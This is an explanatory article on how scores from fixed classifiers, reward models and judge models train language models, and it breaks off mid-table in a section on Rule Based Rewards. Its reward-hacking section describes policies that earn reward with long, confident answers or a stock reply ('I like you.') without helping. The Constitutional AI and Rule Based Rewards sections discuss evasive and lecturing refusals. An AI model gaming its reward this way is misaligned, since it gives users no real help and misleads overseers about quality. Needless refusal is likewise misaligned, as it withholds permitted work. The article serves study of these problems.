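# When a Fixed Classifier Counts as AI Feedback, and Why the Distinction Matters

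## How does a score train a language model?

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers adjust a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. The model generates responses to prompts, a scorer gives each response a number, and an algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The number is called the reward, and the model being trained is called the policy. People could assign every score, but a single run can need millions, so developers usually automate the scoring, often with a second model.

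That second model can be of very different kinds. The Amazon Web Services tutorial *Fine-tune large language models with reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback* uses two models to score the sentence "I like you." One is a hate-speech classifier that Meta had already trained to sort text into "hate" and "not hate"; its output for "not hate" is 4.56. The other is Claude 3 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic. Given a written instruction to rate toxicity from −5 (high) to +5 (low), it outputs +5. For "You are terrible and i hate you." the classifier outputs −2.37 and Claude outputs −4.

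The two scorers agree, and AWS offers either one as the reward for what it calls reinforcement learning from AI feedback. But they may not be "AI feedback" in the same sense, because a developer can change what Claude rates by editing a sentence, but has to retrain the classifier to change what it rates. This difference doesn't affect the training algorithm, which receives only the score.

### The training loop

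Each round of training runs through the same steps:

1. The training program draws a prompt, x, from a dataset, and the policy generates a response, y.
2. The scorer takes the response as input, usually together with the prompt, and outputs one number, r(x,y).
3. The algorithm compares that number with the score it expected the policy to get. The difference is the advantage, A.
4. The algorithm alters the policy's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that responses with a positive advantage become likelier and those with a negative advantage become rarer.

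Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, reduces the last step to one line:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(y|x)

Here θ is the policy's parameters and πθ(y|x) is the probability that the policy generates y given x. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(y|x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make y more likely. The advantage sets how far to move them, and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Nothing in the line refers to the scorer's internals, so a classifier, a language model or a person typing in scores could be used at step 2 without changing the rest of the loop.

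The score usually covers a whole response. If a 200-word answer gets a 3, the algorithm has no direct information about which words earned it. It needs many samples to separate habits that raise the score from those that merely happened to appear in high-scoring responses, which is one reason training runs are long. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI paper that set the pattern for much later work, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used two million prompt-and-response pairs to train a policy.

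Both AWS and Ziegler and colleagues use proximal policy optimization, or PPO. Its distinguishing feature is a limit on how much can be gained by changing the policy in one update. PPO tracks the ratio between the new and the old probability of each token (a word or piece of a word). Once that ratio has moved outside a narrow band, say 0.8 to 1.2, in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further brings no gain. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes this clipping as removing the incentive for larger moves. PPO normally trains another network, the value function, alongside the policy to estimate the expected score in step 3, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

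Small updates can still add up to a large change. Ten updates that each raise a token's probability by 20 per cent multiply it about sixfold. Limiting the total change requires a separate mechanism.

### The penalty for drift

The usual device is to subtract a penalty from the score. Ziegler and colleagues train on a modified reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

- x is the prompt and y the response.
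- r(x,y) is the scorer's output.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy generates y in answer to x.
- ρ(y|x) is the probability that the starting model would have generated the same y. Developers keep a frozen copy of that model for this purpose.
- β is a positive number that the developer chooses to set the weight of the penalty.
- R(x,y) is the reward that the algorithm actually maximises.

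If the policy generates a response exactly as often as the starting model did, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and there is no penalty. The penalty is positive if the response has become more common, and becomes a small bonus if the response has become rarer. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another, so most authors call the whole term the KL penalty.

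Suppose two possible responses to one prompt, partway through training:

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the starting model, ρ | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the current policy, π | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Score, r | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| log(π/ρ) | 2.08 | 0 |
| R with β = 0.5 | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| R with β = 0.1 | 2.79 | 2.50 |

The scorer gives A a higher score than B. With β at 0.5, however, A is already eight times as common as it was, and the penalty more than cancels its lead, so training now shifts towards B. With β at 0.1, the penalty is too weak to cancel the lead, and A keeps becoming more common.

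The policy that maximises the penalised reward gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β). The starting odds of A against B are 1 to 20. If A scores 0.5 higher than B and β is 0.5, those odds are multiplied by e, about 2.7, which leaves A at roughly 1 to 7. If β is 0.1, they are multiplied by e⁵, about 148, and A becomes about seven times as likely as B. The formula depends only on the ratio of score to β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A scorer's numerical scale therefore affects the result of training, even when its ranking of responses stays the same.

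Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's output varied. It also keeps that output close to the kind of text the scorer can rate meaningfully, since a scorer trained on ordinary prose may give arbitrary values to very strange prose. The third reason is specific to their tasks, in which people judged only the style of a continuation. The score did not cover coherence or relevance to the topic, so the penalty had to supply them by making the starting model part of the standard for good behaviour.

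Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shares its main title with Lambert's book, put most weight on the second reason. They argue that without the penalty, a policy may exploit the weaknesses of an imperfect scorer instead of improving. According to Lambert, most implementations still used the penalty in 2026.

### Classifiers: from text to logits

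A classifier takes a text as input and ends in one raw number per category. These numbers are logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1. For a two-category hate-speech classifier with logit a for "not hate" and logit b for "hate", it gives:

P(not hate) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference a − b is the log odds, and a difference of zero means the classifier gives the two categories equal probability.

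A developer can use any of these quantities as the reward, but the choice affects what the policy learns. If one text has "not hate" and "hate" logits of 2 and −2, and another has 4 and −4, the "not hate" probability rises only from 98.2 to 99.97 per cent between them, while the "not hate" logit doubles. A policy trained on the logit can therefore still gain a good deal of reward by making inoffensive text score as even more inoffensive, while one trained on the probability can gain almost none.

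AWS uses the "not hate" logit, which is the source of the 4.56 figure. Hugging Face's guide *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* uses the same logit from the same Meta classifier, which Hugging Face hosts. Ziegler and colleagues used the log odds in a test with a classifier that labels product reviews as positive or negative.

### Reward models: from comparisons to scores

Helpfulness and good style have no ready-made categories, and people find it hard to rate them with consistent numbers. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early trials and asked people to pick the best of several responses instead. A reward model is trained to output a score for a response, and when it learns from choices like these it is also called a preference model. It is usually a language model whose final layer, which predicts the next token, is replaced by a layer that outputs a single number.

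The step from choices to scores relies on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It treats the probability that someone prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as a function of two hidden scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. For each pair, it minimises the loss −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the recorded choice has a probability of 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31, so training pushes harder to raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's.

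A reward model uses the same algebra as the classifier, but its two exponentials belong to two texts under one standard of quality rather than to two categories for one text. A score of zero therefore has no special meaning. Adding 100 to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged because, as Liu and colleagues point out, only differences in reward can be learned from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by shifting and rescaling the scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's responses.

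In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores.

### Judge models and distillation

A judge model is a language model that generates text to score or compare responses, using criteria given to it in words. Claude is the judge model in the AWS tutorial. Lambert reprints a well-known set of instructions for judge models. The model is told to compare two assistants' answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and depth, disregard their order and length, briefly explain its reasoning, and finish with a letter for the winner or a tie.

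Researchers can take a judge model's verdict from its token probabilities instead of its generated text. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, labelled the two candidate responses "1" and "2" and took the probabilities that the judge model gave to those two tokens as its next output. A softmax over the pair might then give 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves how close the decision was.

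A judge model can score every response while the policy trains, or a developer can have it compare a large set of responses beforehand and train a reward model on the results. Lee and colleagues describe the second route as a form of distillation, which means training one model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of another, the teacher. Distillation avoids running a large model at every step, but the criteria are then fixed. The student's input contains only a prompt and a response, with no instructions, so changing the written criteria has no effect on the student until someone collects new judgements and retrains it.

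The term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) originally referred to this second route. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used it for reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from a preference model trained on a language model's choices between responses. Later authors, including AWS, have applied it more widely.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert, who mostly calls it over-optimization, mentions policies that learn to give long, confident answers that score well but help no more than before, and policies that repeat rare tokens because of a quirk in the reward model. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward earns higher scores on new prompts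 as well as old ones, because the problem is a mismatch between the score and the goal.

In the AWS example, if the score depends on the response alone, a policy could answer every question with "I like you." and get 4.56 from the classifier or +5 from Claude, since neither scorer has been set to check whether the response answers the question. Whether the drift penalty prevents this depends on β. Suppose the starting model would give that reply to a question about tax once in a million times, and an ordinary polite answer scores 3.0 on the classifier's scale. A policy that always answers "I like you." has a log ratio of 13.8. With β at 0.5, its penalised reward is 4.56 − 6.91, or −2.35, far below the 3.0 it would get by not changing. With β at 0.1, the penalised reward is 3.18, so training would favour the useless answer over the ordinary one.

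## How does a fixed classifier serve as the reward?

To use a fixed classifier as the reward, a developer usually takes a model trained for another purpose, such as content moderation, and picks one of its outputs for the policy to maximise. This requires no new labels and little computing power. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2019 to 2023. Their policies were tiny by 2026 standards, so the scores below are of historical interest, but people can still misread such scores in the same ways.

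### A classifier in place of people

Ziegler and colleagues mention two earlier projects that used a learned scorer as a reward. Those projects trained models of coherence on existing text, then used them to train systems that wrote summaries and longer passages. Ziegler and colleagues used their own classifier for testing, as a "mock labeler" that stood in for human judges. They wanted to know how many human judgements their method would need, and this was easier to find out with an artificial judge whose every preference they could calculate.

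The classifier was a small network trained to tell positive from negative Amazon product reviews, and the reward was its log odds for "positive". The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book, not a review, and continued it for 24 more tokens.

In some runs, the researchers trained the policy directly on the classifier's log odds. In others, they used the classifier to simulate a person who always picks the continuation with the highest log odds, and trained a reward model on those picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 simulated picks, the policy reached nearly the same log odds as it did with direct access to the classifier.

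Because they knew the reward function exactly, Ziegler and colleagues could also estimate the highest reward that any policy could earn at a given KL divergence from the starting model. After two million continuations, their policy was still well short of that limit, and longer training closed most of the gap. Nobody could run these checks if people supplied the reward, since there is no formula for what a person will prefer. The checks measure how well the algorithm maximises the reward, so they don't depend on how well the classifier recognises happy prose.

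### The comparison with human feedback

Ziegler and colleagues then ran the task with workers from the labelling company Scale AI, who read a book excerpt with four continuations and picked the most "positive and happy" one. The researchers trained a reward model on 5,000 of these choices, then trained a policy on its scores. For each of 1,024 new excerpts, three Scale workers compared this policy's continuations with those of the policy trained on the review classifier. The majority preferred the policy trained on human choices for 77 per cent of the excerpts and the classifier-trained policy for 23 per cent.

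With that many excerpts, sampling error is only about three percentage points either way. Differences between training runs could matter more. Ziegler and colleagues considered them the largest source of uncertainty, and left error bars off their human evaluations because they had no estimate of them. Even so, a margin as wide as 77 to 23 is good evidence that a few thousand judgements made for the task gave a better reward than a classifier trained for a different task.

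The comparison is much weaker evidence that human feedback beats machine feedback. Both policies trained on scores from neural networks that had learned from people, one from Amazon's reviewers and the other from Scale's workers. But those people had answered different questions. A phrase like "arrived on time and works perfectly" is a strong sign of a positive review, but it would hardly make a scene in a novel happier. The networks also differed in size, since the reward model started from the same 36-layer language model as the policy, while the review classifier had six layers. A fairer test would have kept the criterion, the type of text and the network size the same.

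The human-trained policy had a further advantage because the same workforce supplied its training labels and evaluated it. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". It can show that a policy has learned what those workers pick, but not whether their choices match what the researchers wanted. On four-way sentiment choices, the researchers agreed with Scale's workers only 38 per cent of the time, where random guessing would give 25. In a separate experiment on summarising Reddit posts, workers preferred the trained policy's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. The policy was mostly copying whole sentences, and the researchers suspected that workers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy.

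The classifier reward may still have helped somewhat, because the human-trained policy beat the untrained model by a wider margin (88 to 12) than it beat the classifier-trained policy (77 to 23). The table of human evaluations doesn't directly compare the classifier-trained policy with the untrained model.

### Sentiment as "ground truth"

Sentiment classifiers remained popular for testing training methods. Weights & Biases' *Transformer Reinforcement Learning* describes an early demonstration of TRL, the software library that Hugging Face's detoxification example also uses. GPT-2, a small OpenAI language model, completes movie reviews, and a classifier scores how positive they are. The classifier had learned from reviews in the same IMDb collection as the prompts, so it avoided the mismatch between product reviews and fiction. The run took about two hours on one graphics card.

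The most influential use of such a reward was probably in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The method it introduced, DPO, uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy directly on pairs of responses, so that the preferred response in each pair becomes more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. To compare DPO with PPO, the researchers needed a task on which they could measure success exactly, so they used a sentiment classifier as the reward and called it the ground truth.

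For the sentiment experiment in "Direct Preference Optimization", a version of GPT-2 received the first two to eight tokens of 25,000 movie reviews and generated four completions of each. Each set of four completions makes six pairs, for a total of 150,000. In each pair, the preferred completion was the one that the classifier scored as more positive. After training, the same classifier scored the finished policies. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores and DPO had only the pairs.

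Training and testing on one classifier is legitimate here because the experiment compares how well algorithms maximise a given function, and for that purpose the function is correct by definition. Rafailov and colleagues say that the true reward isn't known in real applications, so for summaries and dialogue they used GPT-4 as the evaluator instead. They checked its judgements of summaries against people's.

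They explain in their appendix that they chose a larger sentiment classifier than the usual one because they had found the usual one's rewards "somewhat inaccurate". Ground truth is correct by definition, so they must have been comparing the classifier's scores with some other standard, presumably their own reading of the reviews. That other standard is the one that matters when the claim is about the text and not the algorithm.

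### Detoxifying three language models

Hugging Face's example aims to make existing language models less toxic. It uses the Meta hate-speech classifier from the AWS tutorial as the reward.

The main obstacle was that ordinary models seldom produce toxic text, which left PPO almost nothing to penalise. On a sample of prompts, four untrained models had mean toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hugging Face therefore kept only prompts with a toxicity score above 0.3 in the dataset, since a model is more likely to produce toxic text when the prompt is toxic. The training program cut each prompt to between 10 and 15 tokens, the policy continued it, and PPO trained the policy to raise the classifier's "not hate" logit. Using this logit as the reward had given smoother training than the alternatives.

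Hugging Face trained three models from the research group EleutherAI in this way. It then tested them on a different dataset, giving each model 400 toxic comments and scoring the next 30 tokens it produced:

| Model | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after | Reduction | Reduction in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.1627 | 0.1148 | 29% | 2.5 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.1884 | 0.0916 | 51% | 5.1 |
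| GPT-J 6B | 0.1699 | 0.1510 | 11% | 0.9 |

The last column divides each reduction by the amount that chance alone would typically produce, calculated from the standard deviations that Hugging Face reports and assuming the samples are independent. The reduction for GPT-Neo 2.7B is far larger than chance would explain. For GPT-J, the largest model, the change is no bigger than one would expect from drawing a different 400 comments.

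Hugging Face acknowledges that GPT-J's improvement is less clear and suggests using larger training batches and freezing fewer layers. The example froze some layers, leaving them unchanged during training, so that the model would fit on one graphics card. The weak result may therefore be due more to limited hardware than to the reward. Comparing three models trained under different settings can't show whether classifier rewards work less well on larger models.

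### Who labelled the classifier's data

The classifier came from a research project by the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Sheffield and Facebook AI Research, according to its Hugging Face model card, *LFTW R4 Target*. For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) recruited and trained 20 people and paid them £16 an hour to write and label about 40,000 short English texts. The annotators took some ideas from real hate forums but copied nothing verbatim.

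In each of four rounds, annotators entered sentences into a web page that showed how the current classifier labelled them, and tried to write ones it would misclassify. Other annotators checked the labels, and experts settled disputed cases. The researchers then trained a new classifier on the enlarged collection and used it in the next round. From round 2 onwards, half the entries were existing texts with minimal edits that reversed their label, for example by changing the target from an ethnic group to the local council. People decided the labels, though the classifier influenced which sentences the annotators wrote.

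"R4 Target" means the classifier that annotators attacked in round 4, so it had not learned from that round's data. Its training set had four parts:

- 468,928 entries from 11 older public datasets on hate and toxicity, which other research teams had assembled. Vidgen and colleagues note that datasets in this field follow very different labelling schemes.
- The round 1 training data, repeated five times.
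- The round 2 training data, repeated a hundred times.
- The round 3 training data, once.

Round 2 contributed about 8,000 training texts, each included a hundred times, which makes 800,000 of the roughly 1.3 million entries. So around three-fifths of the entries the classifier learned from came from a team of ten annotators. The criterion in a "fixed" classifier is a mixture of this kind, combining one small team's written guidelines, weighted heavily, with a much larger number of decisions by other teams.

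The project defined hate as abuse directed at group characteristics such as religion or ethnic origin. Its guidelines classed insults to an individual as "not hate", yet Hugging Face's example calls the classifier's two categories "neutral" and "toxic". A policy trained on this reward is trained on the annotators' distinction, regardless of the names the developer gives the categories.

### Testing a policy on its own reward

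A classifier that supplied the reward is a poor test of the trained model. Suppose 20 of every 100 responses from a model are hateful, and a classifier flags 15 of them, misses the other 5, and never flags a harmless response. If training works perfectly, the model stops producing anything the classifier flags and produces everything else in the old proportions. The hate rate measured by the classifier falls from 15 per cent to zero, while the true rate falls from 20 per cent to 5.9 per cent (5 in 85).

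The policy has improved, but the classifier can't detect the hate that remains. It would also measure zero if the policy had moved towards the kind of hate the classifier misses and the true rate had gone up.

This mistake is easy to make with Hugging Face's software. *Toxicity detection measurement*, the standard toxicity test in its evaluation library, loads R4 Target unless the user names another classifier. Anyone who follows the detoxification example and then runs that test with its default settings scores the policy with the same classifier that supplied its training reward.

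The example's before-and-after scores probably came from a classifier other than R4 Target. Hugging Face links the scores to a modified copy of its *Toxicity detection measurement*, hosted by the account that also hosts the detoxified models. The copy looks for the label "offensive" by default, where the original looks for "hate". R4 Target has no "offensive" label, but a classifier from the Danish language project DaNLP does. An evaluation script from February 2023, younesbelkada's *evaluate the toxicity of detoxified models*, loads the modified test with that Danish classifier. The script's other settings match the example, with the same dataset, 400 samples and 30 new tokens.

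If this script produced the published table, the test was independent of the reward but badly suited to the job. According to Hugging Face's *Danish ELECTRA for hate speech (offensive language) detection*, the Danish model detects whether a Danish text is offensive, and it learned from manually labelled social media posts. The three detoxified models write English. Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity* happens to give both classifiers' scores for the same two English sentences:

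| Sentence | R4 Target | Danish classifier |
|---|---|---|
| "she went to the library" | 0.0002 | 0.0176 |
| "he is a douchebag" | 0.8564 | 0.0203 |

The Danish classifier barely distinguishes the two sentences, though two sentences are a very small test. If the result holds more broadly, the fall from 0.1884 to 0.0916 for GPT-Neo 2.7B would mean that training changed the model's output in some way that the classifier responds to. The fall is too large to be chance, but it doesn't establish that the output became half as toxic. Someone could settle that question cheaply by generating new responses from the six models, which are all public, and having English-speaking raters score them.

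A convincing independent test needs a scorer that makes different mistakes from the reward classifier, and another classifier may still make the same ones. In the example with 100 responses, a second classifier that missed the same five would also measure zero. R4 Target's older training data includes some of the most widely used hate-speech datasets, so another English classifier may well have learned from the same labels.

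Vidgen and colleagues ran into a version of this problem while building the classifier. In round 2, it did well when the test texts came from the same annotators as the training texts, but its performance "dropped substantially" when they held out some annotators' work entirely. From then on, they drew about half of each test set from annotators who had written none of the training texts.

For a detoxified policy, the equivalent would be ratings from people who did not label the reward classifier's training data, who use a written definition of toxicity, and who don't know which responses came from the trained model. The prompts should also be new, as Hugging Face's were. Training each model several times would show how much of the change is due to chance. Hugging Face also recommends comparing the diversity and fairness of the outputs before anyone uses the models, which would reveal whether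 a policy gives the same answer, such as "I like you," to every prompt.

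## How does a judge model turn written principles into a reward?

The oldest design has a judge model apply the written criteria, then trains a reward model on the judge's choices before reinforcement learning begins. Later designs use the judge during reinforcement learning, and some of them split the criteria into yes-or-no questions.

### Constitutional AI: principles as labels

When Bai and colleagues developed Constitutional AI at Anthropic, they already had an assistant trained with RLHF to be helpful, but it also helped with harmful requests. They wanted to make it harmless without having people label harmful responses. Human guidance about harm would come from a short list of principles and a few worked examples, partly because nobody can grasp the combined effect of tens of thousands of labels.

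The method has two stages, each with its own 16 principles. In the first, which involves no reward, the helpful assistant answers a provocative prompt, such as a request for help with hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then receives written instructions to criticise its answer according to a principle and then rewrite it. Bai and colleagues ran four such rounds per prompt, then trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning therefore started from a model that already tended to give harmless responses.

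AI feedback enters in the second stage:

1. The model from the first stage generates two responses to each of 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harm. People wrote 42,496 of these prompts and a language model wrote the rest.
2. A program turns each pair into a multiple-choice question. It contains the conversation, one of the 16 principles drawn at random, the two responses marked (A) and (B), and the opening of an answer, "The answer is:".
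3. A judge model, usually one with no training beyond the initial training on text, receives the question after a few solved examples. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to (A) and (B) as its next output and rescale them to add up to 1. These two numbers are the label.
4. The researchers mix the 182,831 labelled pairs with 135,296 comparisons in which people had picked the more helpful response. They train one preference model on the whole collection.
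5. The policy, which starts as a copy of the first-stage model, trains on the preference model's scores, exactly as in RLHF.

One of the principles tells the judge to pick the less harmful response, which "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Suppose the judge gives (A) a probability of 0.30 and (B) 0.10, with the rest spread over other words. Rescaling these two probabilities to sum to 1 gives a label of 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. To match that label under the Bradley–Terry formula, the preference model must score A higher than B by log 3, or about 1.1.

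A similar pair might come with a different principle and get a label of 0.55 to 0.45. The preference model's input doesn't include the principle, so it can only learn a compromise between the 16. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle made the model's scores more robust than using one principle for every label. They also tried having the judge reason in writing before it answered, but this pushed its probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that they clamped them to between 40 and 60 per cent.

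The judge makes all its comparisons before reinforcement learning begins. It had compared responses to roughly one in seven of the about 1.28 million prompts used in those runs. For the rest, the reward depends on how well the preference model generalises. Bai and colleagues also reworded some principles to steer the judge away from accusatory responses, a fault they had seen in over-trained policies, and thought that behaviour improved.

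People made 43 per cent of the comparisons behind this reward, including every judgement of helpfulness, so Bai and colleagues call the preference model a "hybrid" of human and AI labels.

In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting policies were more harmless than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the two sets of labels were based on different criteria. The workers who supplied the human labels chose the more harmless response, and Bai and colleagues think this rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the new tests, they told workers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. This change of instructions may partly explain why the human-trained policies did worse, much as the product-review classifier did worse than human labels in 2019 partly because it had learned a different task.

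### Machine labels against human labels

Lee and colleagues, at Google, made a cleaner comparison. They took collections of response pairs that people had already compared and had a judge model label the same pairs again. They then trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the judge's. Both reward models and both policies started from PaLM 2 XS, the smallest of the Google models in the study, while the judge was the much larger PaLM 2 L. Since the text and network size were the same, the two setups differed mainly in where the labels came from.

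Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the researchers had the judge compare each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and averaged the results. PaLM 2 L chose the same position both times for 18 per cent of pairs, and PaLM 2 XS did so for 56 per cent.

On summaries of Reddit posts, PaLM 2 L's choices matched people's 78 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73 to 77 per cent agreement between human annotators on the same dataset, but the comparison favours the judge because they had kept only the summaries on which annotators felt highly confident, which are presumably easier to judge.

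Human evaluators then compared the finished policies with each other and with a baseline that had only supervised fine-tuning, that is, training to imitate example responses. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the baseline (about 160 characters against 132), and people tend to prefer longer ones. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated what the results would have been at equal length:

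| How often evaluators preferred the first policy | Summaries | Summaries, equal length | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF over baseline | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF over baseline | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| RLAIF over RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

Each policy's lead over the baseline shrinks by about half when summaries of equal length are compared. RLAIF and RLHF still tie, which is good evidence that a large judge model's labels could replace human ones on these two tasks. The researchers estimate that the judge's labels were also more than ten times cheaper.

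For harmless dialogue, evaluators rated each response separately as harmless or harmful. They rated 88 per cent of the RLAIF policy's responses harmless, against 76 per cent for RLHF and 64 per cent for the baseline. This doesn't establish that people are worse than models at recognising harm, because the human labels came from Anthropic's earlier work and Lee's evaluators were answering a new question. On held-out pairs, the reward model trained on machine labels matched the choices of Anthropic's workers less often than the one trained on human labels (69.7 against 72.1 per cent), yet it produced the more harmless policy. The workers' choices were apparently an imperfect guide to what the evaluators would call harmless.

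### Direct RLAIF: the judge inside the loop

In both pipelines described so far, the reward model learns from responses that other models wrote before the run. As training changes the policy, its responses become less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. Lee and colleagues call this staleness. Developers can periodically collect new labels and retrain the reward model, but that takes time.

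Lee and colleagues' alternative, direct RLAIF, leaves out the reward model. For each response, the judge receives a short instruction to rate it from 1 to 10. For summaries, 1 means awful and 10 means perfect. For dialogue, the scale runs from useless and dishonest to perfectly helpful and honest. The training program takes the judge's probability for each of the ten possible ratings, rescales them to add up to 1, and computes the average:

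s(y|x) = Σ i · P(i|y,x), for i from 1 to 10

If the judge gives 6 a probability of 0.2, 7 a probability of 0.5 and 8 a probability of 0.3, the score is 7.1. The program then rescales the score to between −1 and 1, so 7.1 would become about 0.36 if the conversion is linear. Because the score uses the whole distribution, the policy gets a higher reward for a small improvement that moves some probability from 7 to 8, even if 7 stays the most likely rating.

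To keep costs down, the researchers used PaLM 2 XS as the judge. They compared the result with "same-size RLAIF", the standard pipeline with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Evaluators preferred direct RLAIF's summaries 60 per cent of the time, or 56 per cent at equal length. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66 per cent of the time. A model can evidently rate responses well enough that training on its ratings improves its own responses.

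Lee and colleagues suggest that direct RLAIF did better because it avoids both distillation and staleness. Another possible reason is that same-size RLAIF depends on pairwise choices from a model that picked the same position more than half the time, and averaging two contradictory answers tends to produce a label close to a tie. Direct RLAIF avoids this problem by presenting one response at a time. The experiment changed both the form of the question and how the answers reach the policy, so it can't separate the two explanations.

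Direct RLAIF keeps the criterion editable, but it takes more compute than distillation because the judge has to score every response in the run.

### Rule Based Rewards: principles as yes-or-no questions

A principle like "choose the less harmful response" leaves the judge model to decide what counts as harm. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue that a deployed chatbot needs far more detailed rules about which requests to refuse and in what style. The OpenAI team had also noticed that language models answer narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, more accurately than they apply a long policy all at once.

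"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" splits its policy into 21 propositions, each of which is true or false of a given response. How a proposition counts depends on the kind of response the request calls for. A request for malware calls for a "hard refusal", which should briefly apologize and say that the model can't help. A person asking about methods of suicide should get a "soft refusal" with an empathetic apology. Encouraging the user to seek professional help is required in a soft refusal but undesirable in a hard one. Safe requests call for compliance, so refusing them counts as a fault.

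An automated process built around a moderation model sorted the training prompts into these three types. It agreed with human sorting on 85 to 96 per cent of prompts, depending on the type. If a prompt is sorted into the wrong type, training rewards the response under the wrong rules.

During training, a judge model, which Mu and colleagues call the grader, receives each response with a separate question for each relevant proposition. It can answer only yes or no, and the probability of "yes" becomes a number called a feature. Further features come from combining propositions into five classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed". The reward is then a weighted sum, added to the score from an ordinary reward model that learned helpfulness from people:

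R(x,y) = r_help(x,y) + Σ wᵢ · φᵢ(x,y)

Here φᵢ is the i-th feature and wᵢ its weight. A hard refusal has 20 features, 15 from propositions and 5 from classes.

Mu and colleagues chose the weights by fitting them to examples. For each prompt, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. For a request that should get a hard refusal, these might be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one response with disallowed content. Fitting minimises a loss for each pair in which one response should rank above the other:

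max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

The loss is zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. With so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The human labels came from the researchers, who marked 518 responses proposition by proposition to refine the wording of the grader's questions.

### One refusal, worked through

Mu and colleagues give example replies to the prompt "How to create a bomb". The policy trained with rules apologises and refuses in one sentence. A policy trained only for helpfulness also apologises and refuses, but it says it does not want to discuss dangerous weapons, describes its role, and offers help with something that doesn't threaten people's lives. The researchers label this second reply a "Bad Judgy Refusal".

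The table shows how the rules could separate the two replies and a hypothetical third that gives instructions. The probabilities are invented, and the table includes only 5 of the 15 propositions.

| Proposition | Role in a hard refusal | Short refusal | Lecturing refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a short apology | Required | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| States inability to comply | Required | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
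| Adds content beyond a brief refusal | Must be false | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Contains judgemental language | Unacceptable | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A reply is ideal if the first two propositions are true and the other three false. For the short refusal, multiplying the probabilities of those five outcomes gives 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.91. The values for the other classes are calculated the same way. In this simplified version, an acceptable reply is a refusal with added content but no judgement, and an unacceptable one is judgemental without disallowed content. Rescaling the values to add up to 1 gives the class probabilities below.

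The fitted weights vary with the helpfulness model, so the example uses a simple set that Mu and colleagues tried as an alternative. It omits the separate weights for individual propositions, and the helpfulness scores are again invented.

| | Weight | Short refusal | Lecturing refusal | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Acceptable, with flaws in style | 1/3 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
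| Unacceptable | −1/3 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
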